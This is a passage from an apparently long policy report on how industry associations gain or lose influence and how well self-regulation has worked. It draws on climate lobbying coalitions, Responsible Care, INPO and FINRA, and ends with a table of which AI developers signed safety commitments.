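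Pagliari and Young found only mixed evidence that companies support other industries because they depend on them, such as banks for loans or energy companies for power. Industries that contributed more to the economy's total output tended to get more support. However, banks didn't get noticeably more support in Europe than in the United States, even though European companies depend on them more for finance. Telecommunications companies also got much less support, although nearly every business needs their services.

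The telecommunications result suggests that AI developers shouldn't rely on help from the many businesses that use their models, though the same reasoning might lead them to expect it. A business that uses AI might even prefer stricter rules for developers if these made the business less likely to be blamed for a model's mistakes.

Pagliari and Young didn't study whether the letters changed the final rules. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) did look at results. It analysed joint comments on nearly 350 US rules and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from coalitions dominated by business. Larger and better-funded coalitions also had more influence, as did those that lobbied on less prominent issues.

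This fits the pension funds case, in which trade unions and employers formed an unusual alliance. If a rule's usual supporters and opponents agree, an official can reasonably assume that a change will be popular. A few companies with varied allies could therefore be more persuasive than a whole industry that has no allies.

Such alliances are uncommon, at least in the EU. Truijens and Hanegraaff cite a study of 70 EU proposals in which only 9 per cent of citizen groups and 6 per cent of business groups joined a coalition with the other kind. They also expect these coalitions to be risky. Officials are impressed because the members normally disagree, but such members are also more likely to fall out with each other.

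### Firms choose when to unite

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because firms choose when to lobby together. They may do so when they expect to win, since a firm has more reason to pay its share of a campaign that is likely to succeed. United industries would then win more often even if unity had no effect.

Haeder and Yackee studied 1,526 regulations, of which only 126 attracted any lobbying at this stage of review. They suggest that groups may save their efforts for rules they think they can change. Their statistical method corrects for differences between the rules that attracted lobbying and those that didn't, but not for the reasons lobbyists agreed on some rules and disagreed on others.

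The opposite bias is also possible. Firms that normally compete may unite only when a government threatens all of them with something expensive. If the government is determined to act, they will probably lose, and unity will seem to have achieved nothing. This could help explain why, in Dür and colleagues' study, business did no better when it was united.

An industry can also look more successful if it asks for less. Suppose one company wants to remove 80 per cent of a rule's requirements and another wants to remove 20 per cent. Their association asks the government to remove the 20 per cent that both dislike, and the government agrees. A researcher who compares the request with the result will record a complete success, but the first company got only a quarter of what it wanted. The Group of Nine similarly kept its members together by avoiding subjects on which they disagreed.

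If the two companies can't agree even on that, the association may say nothing. A study of active lobbying could then miss one of the main ways division reduces an industry's influence. Dür and colleagues, for example, had to leave out proposals on which no one lobbied, because there were no demands to compare with the outcome.

A better test would compare how officials responded to one industry request before and after a major firm publicly turned against it. The rest of the industry would be asking the same officials for the same thing, so a change in the response would be easier to attribute to the split. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as an election or an accident at about the same time.

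## Case histories of associations that lost or expelled members

Researchers can compare how officials treated an association before and after a split when the split is public and has a known date. Companies publicly left the Global Climate Coalition in the late 1990s and the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009, and the Financial Services Roundtable removed nearly half of its members in 2017.

### The Global Climate Coalition

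The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a leading US business association, set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose compulsory cuts in carbon emissions. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, traced its history through tax filings, congressional testimony, archives and interviews. The coalition grew from 16 member organisations to 79 by 1991. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up almost half of its membership on average. Oil and gas made up only 15 per cent, but the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil companies.

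The coalition argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify compulsory emissions cuts. That position became harder to defend in December 1995, when the United Nations' climate science panel concluded that the evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. In the same month, the coalition's own scientists told it that nearly all the arguments against mainstream climate science were false. The coalition still joined a public attack on a lead author of the panel's report, but the attack failed to persuade the governments negotiating a climate treaty.

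BP left the coalition in October 1996, according to Brulle, though edie's *The stage is set for US to resume leadership* dates its departure to 1997 and Shell's to 1998. The largest wave of departures came between December 1999 and March 2000, when Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, General Motors and the electricity company Southern left. As Dunn pointed out in *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*, the coalition then had no carmakers and only two oil producers.

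Some of these companies still shared the coalition's main aim of defeating the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that required developed countries to cut emissions. General Motors said its departure didn't reflect a change in its position, according to CorpWatch's *USA*. Ford said the coalition had become an obstacle to pursuing environmental initiatives credibly. When DaimlerChrysler left, the coalition said in a statement held by the document archive Climate Files that its position and the company's remained identical.

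General Motors therefore looks more like a free rider than a dissenting outsider. It still wanted the treaty to fail but left other firms to bear the burden of opposing it. That burden was mainly damage to their reputations, because shareholders and environmental campaigners were putting pressure on members. The dues were small for such large companies, between $2,500 and $10,000 in 1994.

The Global Climate Coalition responded by admitting only trade associations. In *GCC announces 2nd phase of strategic restructuring* (2000), it claimed to represent nearly every sector of the US economy. A carmaker could now support the coalition through its trade association without appearing on the membership list.

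The departures had little visible effect on the coalition's standing with government. The Clinton administration backed binding emissions cuts in July 1996, before BP left. A year later, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The coalition had helped gather support for that vote, but such a large majority probably didn't depend on one lobby. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 and the United States signed it the following November, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate for approval.

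President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, a year after General Motors left the Global Climate Coalition. That June, a State Department official prepared talking points for a meeting with the coalition, according to Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting*. In them, the official credited the coalition's input as part of the reason for Bush's decision and included a question about what alternatives to Kyoto it would support. The credit is weak evidence that the coalition changed Bush's decision, because it may have been a courtesy, but the meeting shows that the coalition still had access to the administration.

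The Global Climate Coalition announced its closure in January 2002, saying that it had "served its purpose", according to SourceWatch's *Global Climate Coalition*. The loss of so many members surely weakened it, but so did its apparent success. When it tried to raise money in 1998 for another campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, most member companies weren't interested because they expected the Senate to block the treaty anyway.

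### The US Chamber of Commerce

In 2009, the US House of Representatives voted 219–212 for a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them (WBUR, 2010). The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill and threatened to sue the Environmental Protection Agency over the agency's plans to regulate emissions. One of the Chamber's vice-presidents called for a public trial of the evidence that global warming endangers human health.

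The electricity companies PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon resigned from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, followed by Apple. Nike left the board but remained a member, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Chamber of Commerce president shrugs off defections*. Unlike General Motors, Apple left because it disagreed with the association's policy. In its resignation letter, quoted in Fortune's *Apple quits Chamber of Commerce* (2009), Apple said it supported regulating emissions. The Chamber replied that some companies stood to gain more than others from the proposals under discussion, The Washington Times (2009) reported.

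Most companies that disagreed with the Chamber stayed. NRDC, an environmental group that campaigned against the Chamber's climate policy, listed General Electric and Johnson & Johnson among the members that said it didn't represent their views on climate. *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (Meager, 2024) draws on interviews with former sustainability chiefs from three large technology companies, who described the same problem. One said their company's agreement with the Chamber on cybersecurity, data privacy and tax outweighed the disagreement about climate.

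Selective benefits don't fully explain this, because a lower tax would also help companies that had left. Stigler's argument that firms pay to influence what an association asks for explains it better, since a company that resigns over climate policy also gives up its say in the association's tax lobbying.

Members can also contradict an association without leaving it. Meager reports that Salesforce, Microsoft and Google publicly backed a California climate disclosure law while the state's chamber of commerce fought it. A campaigner told Meager that such companies had saved the law.

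The US Chamber's president, Tom Donohue, at first insisted that the resignations would not change its position. He later said that new members and revenue had more than made up for the losses, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House confronts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce*.

On 3 November, however, the Chamber's chief lobbyist, Bruce Josten, sent the Senate a more conciliatory letter, which Talking Points Memo's *Chamber* (2009) published in full. Josten wrote that the question was how to address climate change, not whether to. He praised some ideas from 12 senators of both parties, but promised to keep opposing bills that would cost American jobs or leave the EPA free to regulate emissions under existing law.

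Talking Points Memo thought the letter committed the Chamber to nothing, while CBS News, in *U.S. Chamber Of Commerce*, saw some movement in it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, thought the Chamber had given in, and its *U.S. Chamber Caves to Special Interests on Energy-Rationing Legislation* (2009) urged small businesses to resign. The Chamber thus faced calls from both sides for members to leave, which gave it a reason to stay vague.

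The Chamber lost standing at the White House around the time of the resignations. Valerie Jarrett, President Obama's liaison to business, said that the Chamber had been the "sole intermediary" for companies and that the administration now dealt with them directly. HuffPost's *White House Turns Its Guns On The Chamber Of Commerce* quotes an Obama adviser as saying that the resignations had "given us pause".

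But the administration had been meeting corporate leaders privately since June, before the vice-president's remarks and the resignations that followed. The Chamber was also fighting Obama's plan for a consumer protection agency, and a Washington Post article summarised in KFF Health News' *White House Rallies Support For Health Care Bills* traced the feud to health care. The resignations probably gave the White House a useful argument for a change it had already begun. The Chamber still had some access, and Obama's chief of staff agreed to speak to its board in November.

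The resignations also drew attention to how many businesses the Chamber spoke for. It said it represented more than 3 million, but most of these belonged only to state or local chambers. Its spokesman told Columbia Journalism Review that it had about 360,000 direct members (*Chamber of Confusion*, 2009). Losing four barely changed that number, but Apple and Exelon were well known. According to American Security Project's *Do U.S. Chamber Defections Reflect New Dynamic in Climate Debate?*, the climate bill's Senate sponsors cited Exelon's departure as a sign of momentum.

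Despite that momentum, Senate Democratic leader Harry Reid dropped the climate bill in July 2010 because he didn't have the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster (EESI, *Senate drops plans for climate bill*). No Republican senator would support it.

The House bill that the Chamber had opposed therefore never became law, but the Chamber's lobbying may not have been the reason. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reports that the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the strategy of the US Climate Action Partnership, the coalition of companies and environmental groups that was the main backer of the effort. The coalition concentrated on making deals in Congress and expected its business members to win over Republicans, instead of building public support. On this account, companies that backed the bill had no more success with Republican senators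 than the companies that left the Chamber did.

### The Financial Services Roundtable

The Roundtable represented large American financial companies, including banks, insurers and asset managers. According to Egerod and colleagues, some members came to believe that this variety had made it lose focus. In December 2017, with about two months' notice, its board decided to keep only Visa, Mastercard and banks with at least $25 billion in assets.

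The new rule forced out 37 firms, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was due to become the Roundtable's next chairman. Membership depended on a firm's size and line of business, so a member could not keep its place by paying more or changing its views.

Bank of America organised the change. The largest banks may also have had more votes than other members. The Roundtable's bylaws from 1993, when it had a different name, gave the 40 largest eligible institutions four representatives each, the next 40 three each and the next 45 two each. Egerod and colleagues suspect that a similar rule was still in force, but they don't have the later bylaws.

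Soon afterwards, the Roundtable merged with another banking group, the Clearing House Association, to form the Bank Policy Institute. The head of the Clearing House Association, who had worked on regulatory policy at JP Morgan, took over from the Roundtable's chief executive, a former state governor. The new body planned to rely more on detailed research and less on simple messages and campaign donations.

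Egerod and colleagues consider these changes too recent to show how they affected the banks' influence on policy. The new institute can probably take clearer positions on rules for large banks, because no insurer or asset manager has to agree to them. But it can no longer claim to speak for insurers, so officials writing a rule for the whole financial sector would have to consult other associations too.

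### Broad or narrow membership

These associations faced a similar choice between a broad membership and clear positions. A broad membership gives an association more weight with officials and a stronger claim to speak for its industry, but its positions have to be vague enough for very different firms to accept. The Chamber's letter shows this drawback. The Roundtable gave up a broad membership for focus, while the Global Climate Coalition tried to keep both by leaving trade associations to deal with their own members' disagreements.

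A broad association can still take a clear position when only a few of its members care strongly about the issue, but that position may not represent the typical member. A former sustainability chief told Meager that fossil fuel companies push hardest on climate policy because their survival may depend on it, while most other members consider it secondary.

An association's rules can also allow it to take a clear position despite a deep split. Egerod and colleagues describe how the US Chamber came to support President Kennedy's 1962 bill to reduce trade barriers. Its board had backed the bill on an emergency basis, except for the bill's aid to firms and workers harmed by imports. The board still needed approval from the annual meeting.

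About 1,000 delegates attended, and many wanted to keep tariffs or thought the Chamber was too divided to take a side. They voted the board's position down twice. A board member warned that if the position failed, the Chamber would still support the bill under its 1960 general trade policy but could not oppose the aid. The board called a third vote and the position passed, though one delegate complained that half the room had emptied by then.

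The Chamber then lobbied for the bill alongside the White House and trade unions, and its support was very important, according to contemporary reports. The bill became law, including the aid for workers that the Chamber had voted to oppose. NAM was also divided over trade but took no position. Officials gained an active ally in the Chamber but not in NAM, largely because the Chamber's leaders were willing to overrule many of their members.

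NAM later changed its leaders without narrowing its membership. In the 1950s, several of its presidents belonged to the John Birch Society, a far-right group that called the civil rights movement a communist plot. NAM was losing about an eighth of its members each year, mostly to mergers and cost-cutting. It needed dues from larger manufacturers, whose executives tended to be more liberal. Its staff allied with these executives, and NAM rewrote its bylaws in 1961. By 1964, executives from companies such as General Electric and US Steel had replaced the old leaders on its executive committee.

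When Congress passed the Civil Rights Act that year, NAM held seminars at which government officials explained the law to thousands of businesspeople. NAM had fought a major labour law in the 1930s, so this was a large change in its relations with government. Most of its members were still small, conservative manufacturers. Drawing on Jennifer Delton's 2020 history of NAM, Egerod and colleagues argue that it could not have changed course under its old leaders.

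The companies planning SAFA face a similar choice. Three founders can agree on standards more easily than a dozen, but the White House reportedly wanted industry consensus before it became involved.

The histories of the coalition, the Chamber and the Roundtable can't show how often an association loses influence when it loses members. These cases are well known because the splits were dramatic, and associations that quietly compromised to keep their members would be much harder to find. All three are American, and two concern climate policy. None can be compared with a similar association that kept its members and dealt with the same officials, so it is hard to separate the effect of the split from that of a new president or a dispute over health care.

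The two climate cases also involve associations that wanted to stop something. The Chamber's side needed only 41 of the 100 senators to block the bill, because the bill's supporters needed 60. An association can probably survive more division when it is defending existing policy than when it wants a new law. A divided association did help to pass the 1962 trade bill, but the president was already on its side.

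## Evaluations of self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

An association that keeps all its members may still fail to change how they behave. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in the US chemical industry, because the government publishes data on factories' toxic emissions and many chemical firms never joined the industry's programme. Nuclear power and stockbroking have stronger self-regulatory organisations, but nearly every firm belongs to them, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members.

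### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership.

The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

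King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the factories. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with those expected from a factory of its size in the same line of business.

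By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. After accounting for other differences, they found that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2.

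The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a method that relies on firms that joined or left during the period. Few firms did either, so this result rested on little data. King and Lenox concluded that Responsible Care had not made its members improve faster, but were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association could report large reductions by its members even if its programme had contributed nothing. The American Chemistry Council reports that injury and illness rates at Responsible Care companies fell by more than 24 per cent between 2017 and 2024. Without a comparison with similar non-members, that fall is also weak evidence of the programme's effect.

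Comparing members with non-members can also mislead. If firms with stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, they might have improved slowly whatever the programme did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this. They also criticised some of the data that King and Lenox had used to estimate factories' size in earlier years. Factories reported their change in output so inconsistently that one whose output fell by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

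Like Hoberg and Neretina, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the factory they were studying. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow may become more likely to join Responsible Care. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also enters the programme, although that plant's own pollution hasn't changed. The method assumes that Dow doesn't also use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

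An early draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7 to 9 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The version Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms over the same years and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase from joining offset three to four years of those cuts.

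The size of the increase evidently depends on the sample and the method. But neither version found that membership made the average member's plant cleaner, as the association had promised it would.

### Why weak programmes attract poor performers

King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, well known and focused on chemicals. This fits Olson's theory, since such firms have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members polluted more than other firms in their own sectors, and tended to operate in dirtier sectors.

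A firm with a poor record has more to gain from a good label because it is more likely to face lawsuits, protests and inspections. After an accident, it can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. If outsiders can't tell which members follow the code, the label protects all of them equally. Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer attracts the people or firms that those making it least want.

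Suppose a clean firm and a dirty firm are considering a programme that doesn't check its members:

| | Clean firm | Dirty firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the label | 6 | 10 |
| Dues | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of following the code | 3 | 12 |
| Net gain from joining and following the code | 1 | −4 |
| Net gain from joining and ignoring the code | 4 | 8 |

Both firms join. The dirty firm ignores the code, and the clean firm would also gain by ignoring it, a problem known as moral hazard. If the public then learns that many members are dirty and the label loses half its value, a clean firm that follows the code loses 2 by belonging, while a dirty firm that ignores it still gains 3. Clean firms, which gave the label its value, therefore leave first. Checking members and expelling those that ignored the code would keep the dirty firm out, because following the code would cost it more than the label is worth.

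Responsible Care didn't unravel in this way. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join after 1990. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) suggests that leading firms such as Dow and DuPont stayed because they depended so much on the industry's reputation that the programme was worth having even with laggards in it.

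Lenox also describes a study he did with Jennifer Nash, which covered four trade association programmes and more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that didn't comply. This is the most direct evidence that expulsion matters, but four programmes are too few to rule out that other differences between them explain the result. The study also concerns which firms join, and a programme could attract clean firms without making them cleaner.

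### Accidents and outside auditors

The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They counted only accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalisations, according to their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

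That estimate relies on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution can push a firm into Responsible Care without directly affecting its accidents. This is questionable, because a firm under pressure to stop leaks might also make its plants safer. A second method, which compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, also found a reduction, but a much smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

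Other firms seem to have benefited too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the rest of the industry after a major crisis, and less after Responsible Care began. The results suggest that accidents at participating firms in particular became less damaging to other firms. Firms could get this protection without joining the programme. It may have arisen because people rightly believed that members had become safer, or because the programme's label reassured people more than it should have.

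The industry argued that critics were judging an outdated programme. It said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and required outside verification of a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, an independent auditor had to certify every participant.

King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would allow the programme to "achieve its promise". *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents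 at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

Neither result proves that certification had no effect, and serious accidents are rare enough that a modest effect would be hard to detect. One possible explanation for the results is that auditors were checking the wrong thing. If a code asks for a plan to reduce waste, an auditor can confirm that the plan exists even if emissions stay the same. Another is that the association was reluctant to expel dues-paying members, even if auditors reported failures.

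### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that companies needed to do more than obey the regulations, and it urged the industry to set and enforce higher standards for itself. The electricity companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

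Nuclear plant operators had a strong reason to care about one another's plants, because one badly run plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. INPO's founding chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees made this the theme of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a detailed history of INPO, and judged the organization a surprising success.

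INPO has no legal authority over its members and relies mainly on inspections. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how INPO at that time evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards higher than the legal minimum. INPO told companies what to achieve but not how. Its inspection teams include staff on loan from other companies, so a plant's managers hear criticism from people who do the same job.

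Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists several ways it holds companies to account. INPO gives plants numerical grades, uses blunt language, follows up on problems and briefs chief executives on inspection results. The grades can influence what a company pays for insurance, and INPO sends its reports to an insurer that the nuclear companies sponsor. A poor evaluation can also damage a company's standing among its peers.

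The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, can fine a company or close a reactor. Its inspectors must read INPO's evaluations but may not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. This lets companies speak openly to INPO while the threat of NRC penalties remains. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice chosen to disclose its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

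INPO officials told GAO that companies would become defensive and less candid if INPO's reports were public. But this secrecy may have kept the public from learning about some safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

INPO also partly gained the third kind of leverage described at the start, trust to regulate in the state's place. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar but more comprehensive evaluations. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections.

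Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US company with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. Serious accidents were already rare, so their absence is only limited evidence that INPO has made plants safer. Camacho also cites 1998 modelling by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Shutdowns are a better measure than accidents because they happen often enough to show a trend.

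INPO's effect is still hard to separate from the effects of other changes after 1979, including the NRC's own rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that researchers can't easily identify a programme's effect when nearly all the firms in an industry adopt it at once. The case for INPO therefore depends heavily on the judgement of people who have watched it work. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.

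The conditions that helped INPO may also be unusual. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that it had few members and that government regulation limited economic competition between them. A company could share a safety improvement without much worry that it would lose customers to a company that copied it. In 2010, the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling, where companies do compete. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

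Nuclear power is now becoming more competitive too. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. INPO designed its methods for large conventional plants, so start-ups may have good reasons to hesitate besides wanting to avoid the cost.

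The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees is right, that culture depends in part on the regulator's willingness to step in. A good record of self-regulation could therefore lead a government to cut back the oversight that helped self-regulation work.

### FINRA

Stockbrokers in the United States have much less choice about joining an industry association. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, and to join a securities association that the SEC oversees. In practice, this means FINRA, a private non-profit formed in 2007 by merging the National Association of Securities Dealers with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. FINRA is the model for the AI developers' planned SAFA.

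When membership is compulsory, few firms can free-ride or dissent from outside the association. A broker that objects to a rule can only argue for a different one or stop trading with the public.

FINRA writes rules, sets qualifying exams, inspects firms and monitors trading. If a firm contests a charge brought by FINRA staff, a hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA can fine or expel firms and bar individuals from working for any member firm. In 2021, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation to customers, over failures that included misleading information and service outages.

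The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's board includes more people from outside the industry than from within it. FINRA is therefore an unusual kind of self-regulator, since firms pay for most of it through their fees but can't control it as they would an ordinary trade association.

Some critics think FINRA is too lenient. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to study US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, which includes customer complaints that ended in a settlement. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit further misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Repeat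 offenders remained in the industry even though FINRA had universal membership and the power to bar people.

FINRA has also missed serious fraud. In 2009, a committee of its board reviewed how FINRA had handled the case of Allen Stanford, whose firm sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. The committee found that FINRA and its predecessor had received several credible warnings and failed to investigate them properly. The SEC had also received warnings about Stanford, so this failure doesn't show that a government agency would have done better.

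Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private body. When FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, Alpine sued. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC could review the decision, because this would probably violate constitutional limits on giving government power to private organisations. Expulsion is an effective threat because it ends a firm's business, and the court wanted a public official to review it first for the same reason.

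Researchers cannot observe how the same brokers would behave without FINRA. Comparing them with investment advisers, who answer directly to the SEC or to state regulators, would not isolate FINRA's effect. Advisers are paid for advice and often manage clients' money, which is a different job with different legal duties, and many people work as both advisers and brokers.

### Which differences explain the results

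| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the industry inside | About 9% of firms in 1990, but most of the output | Every US company operating a nuclear plant | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public |
| Sanctions | Expulsion in theory but unused in the 1990s; outside certification from 2005 | Peer pressure, grades that can affect insurance, disclosure to the regulator | Fines, suspensions, bars and expulsion |
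| State backing | No regulator standing behind the codes | The NRC can fine companies and close plants | The law compels membership and the SEC supervises |
| Result | No faster fall in pollution, and probably a slower one; fewer serious accidents; no detectable gain from certification | Fewer unexpected shutdowns, but no comparison group | Persistent misconduct by some advisers, but no comparison group |

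INPO and FINRA both have nearly universal membership and a government regulator, and Responsible Care had neither, so the three cases can't show which matters more. The two may also be hard to separate in practice, because a regulator gives firms a reason to join. FINRA brings thousands of competing firms under one set of rules, but only because the law makes them join. INPO got companies to join without a legal requirement, but in a much smaller industry where they had little reason to compete on safety.

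The evidence on sanctions is somewhat stronger because it comes from comparisons between similar firms. It suggests that a programme willing to expel members can avoid attracting the worst performers, and that adding auditors to a programme with a weak enforcement record may achieve little. It doesn't show that harsher penalties would have made Responsible Care's members pollute less. FINRA's experience is also a reason not to expect too much from even severe penalties.

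Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents but not pollution, although its sanctions were equally weak for both. An explosion destroys a company's property and makes the news, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on the neighbours. Nuclear plants also have a financial reason to prevent accidents. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million. Firms may follow shared safety rules largely because doing so saves them money, in which case an association helps mainly by showing them how to do it.

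The new reactor companies could eventually allow a better test of the effects of INPO membership. If some of them operate outside INPO, researchers will be able to compare members and non-members under the same regulator for the first time. They would still have to account for the differences between small experimental reactors and large conventional ones, and for any inspections the NRC has stopped doing by then.

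## Which AI developers signed, signed in part or refused

Since 2023, governments and rival companies have offered AI developers separate agreements, and most developers have accepted some but not others. AI developers have no single body like INPO, to which every US nuclear operator belongs, or FINRA, which US brokers have to join.

### The record since 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden White House, among other things, that they would have outside experts help test their models before release and would share information about risks. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, made the same promises that September.

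The July signatories also promised to create or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined.

At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below that level. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

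The table adds the three most recent instruments and shows the position in early December 2026. The list of Frontier Model Forum members comes from the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The EU column comes from the list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in September 2026.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code | White House accord 2026 | SAFA |
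|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Signed | Signed | All chapters | Signed | Planning it |
| Google | Founder | Signed | Signed | All chapters | Signed | Planning it |
| OpenAI | Founder | Signed | Signed | All chapters | Signed | Planning it |
| Microsoft | Founder | Signed | Signed | All chapters | Attended, didn't sign | Not a planner |
| Amazon | Joined 2024 | Signed | Signed | All chapters | Attended, didn't sign | Not a planner |
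| Meta | Joined 2024 | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Not a planner |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Not a member | Not signed | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed | Not a planner |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Signed (September) | Signed later | Not listed | Signed | Not a planner |
| Zhipu AI | Not a member | Not signed | Signed | Not listed | Not signed | Not a planner |
| MiniMax | Not a member | Not signed | Signed later | Not listed | Not signed | Not a planner |
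| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Not members | Not signed | Not signed | Not listed | Not signed | Not planners |

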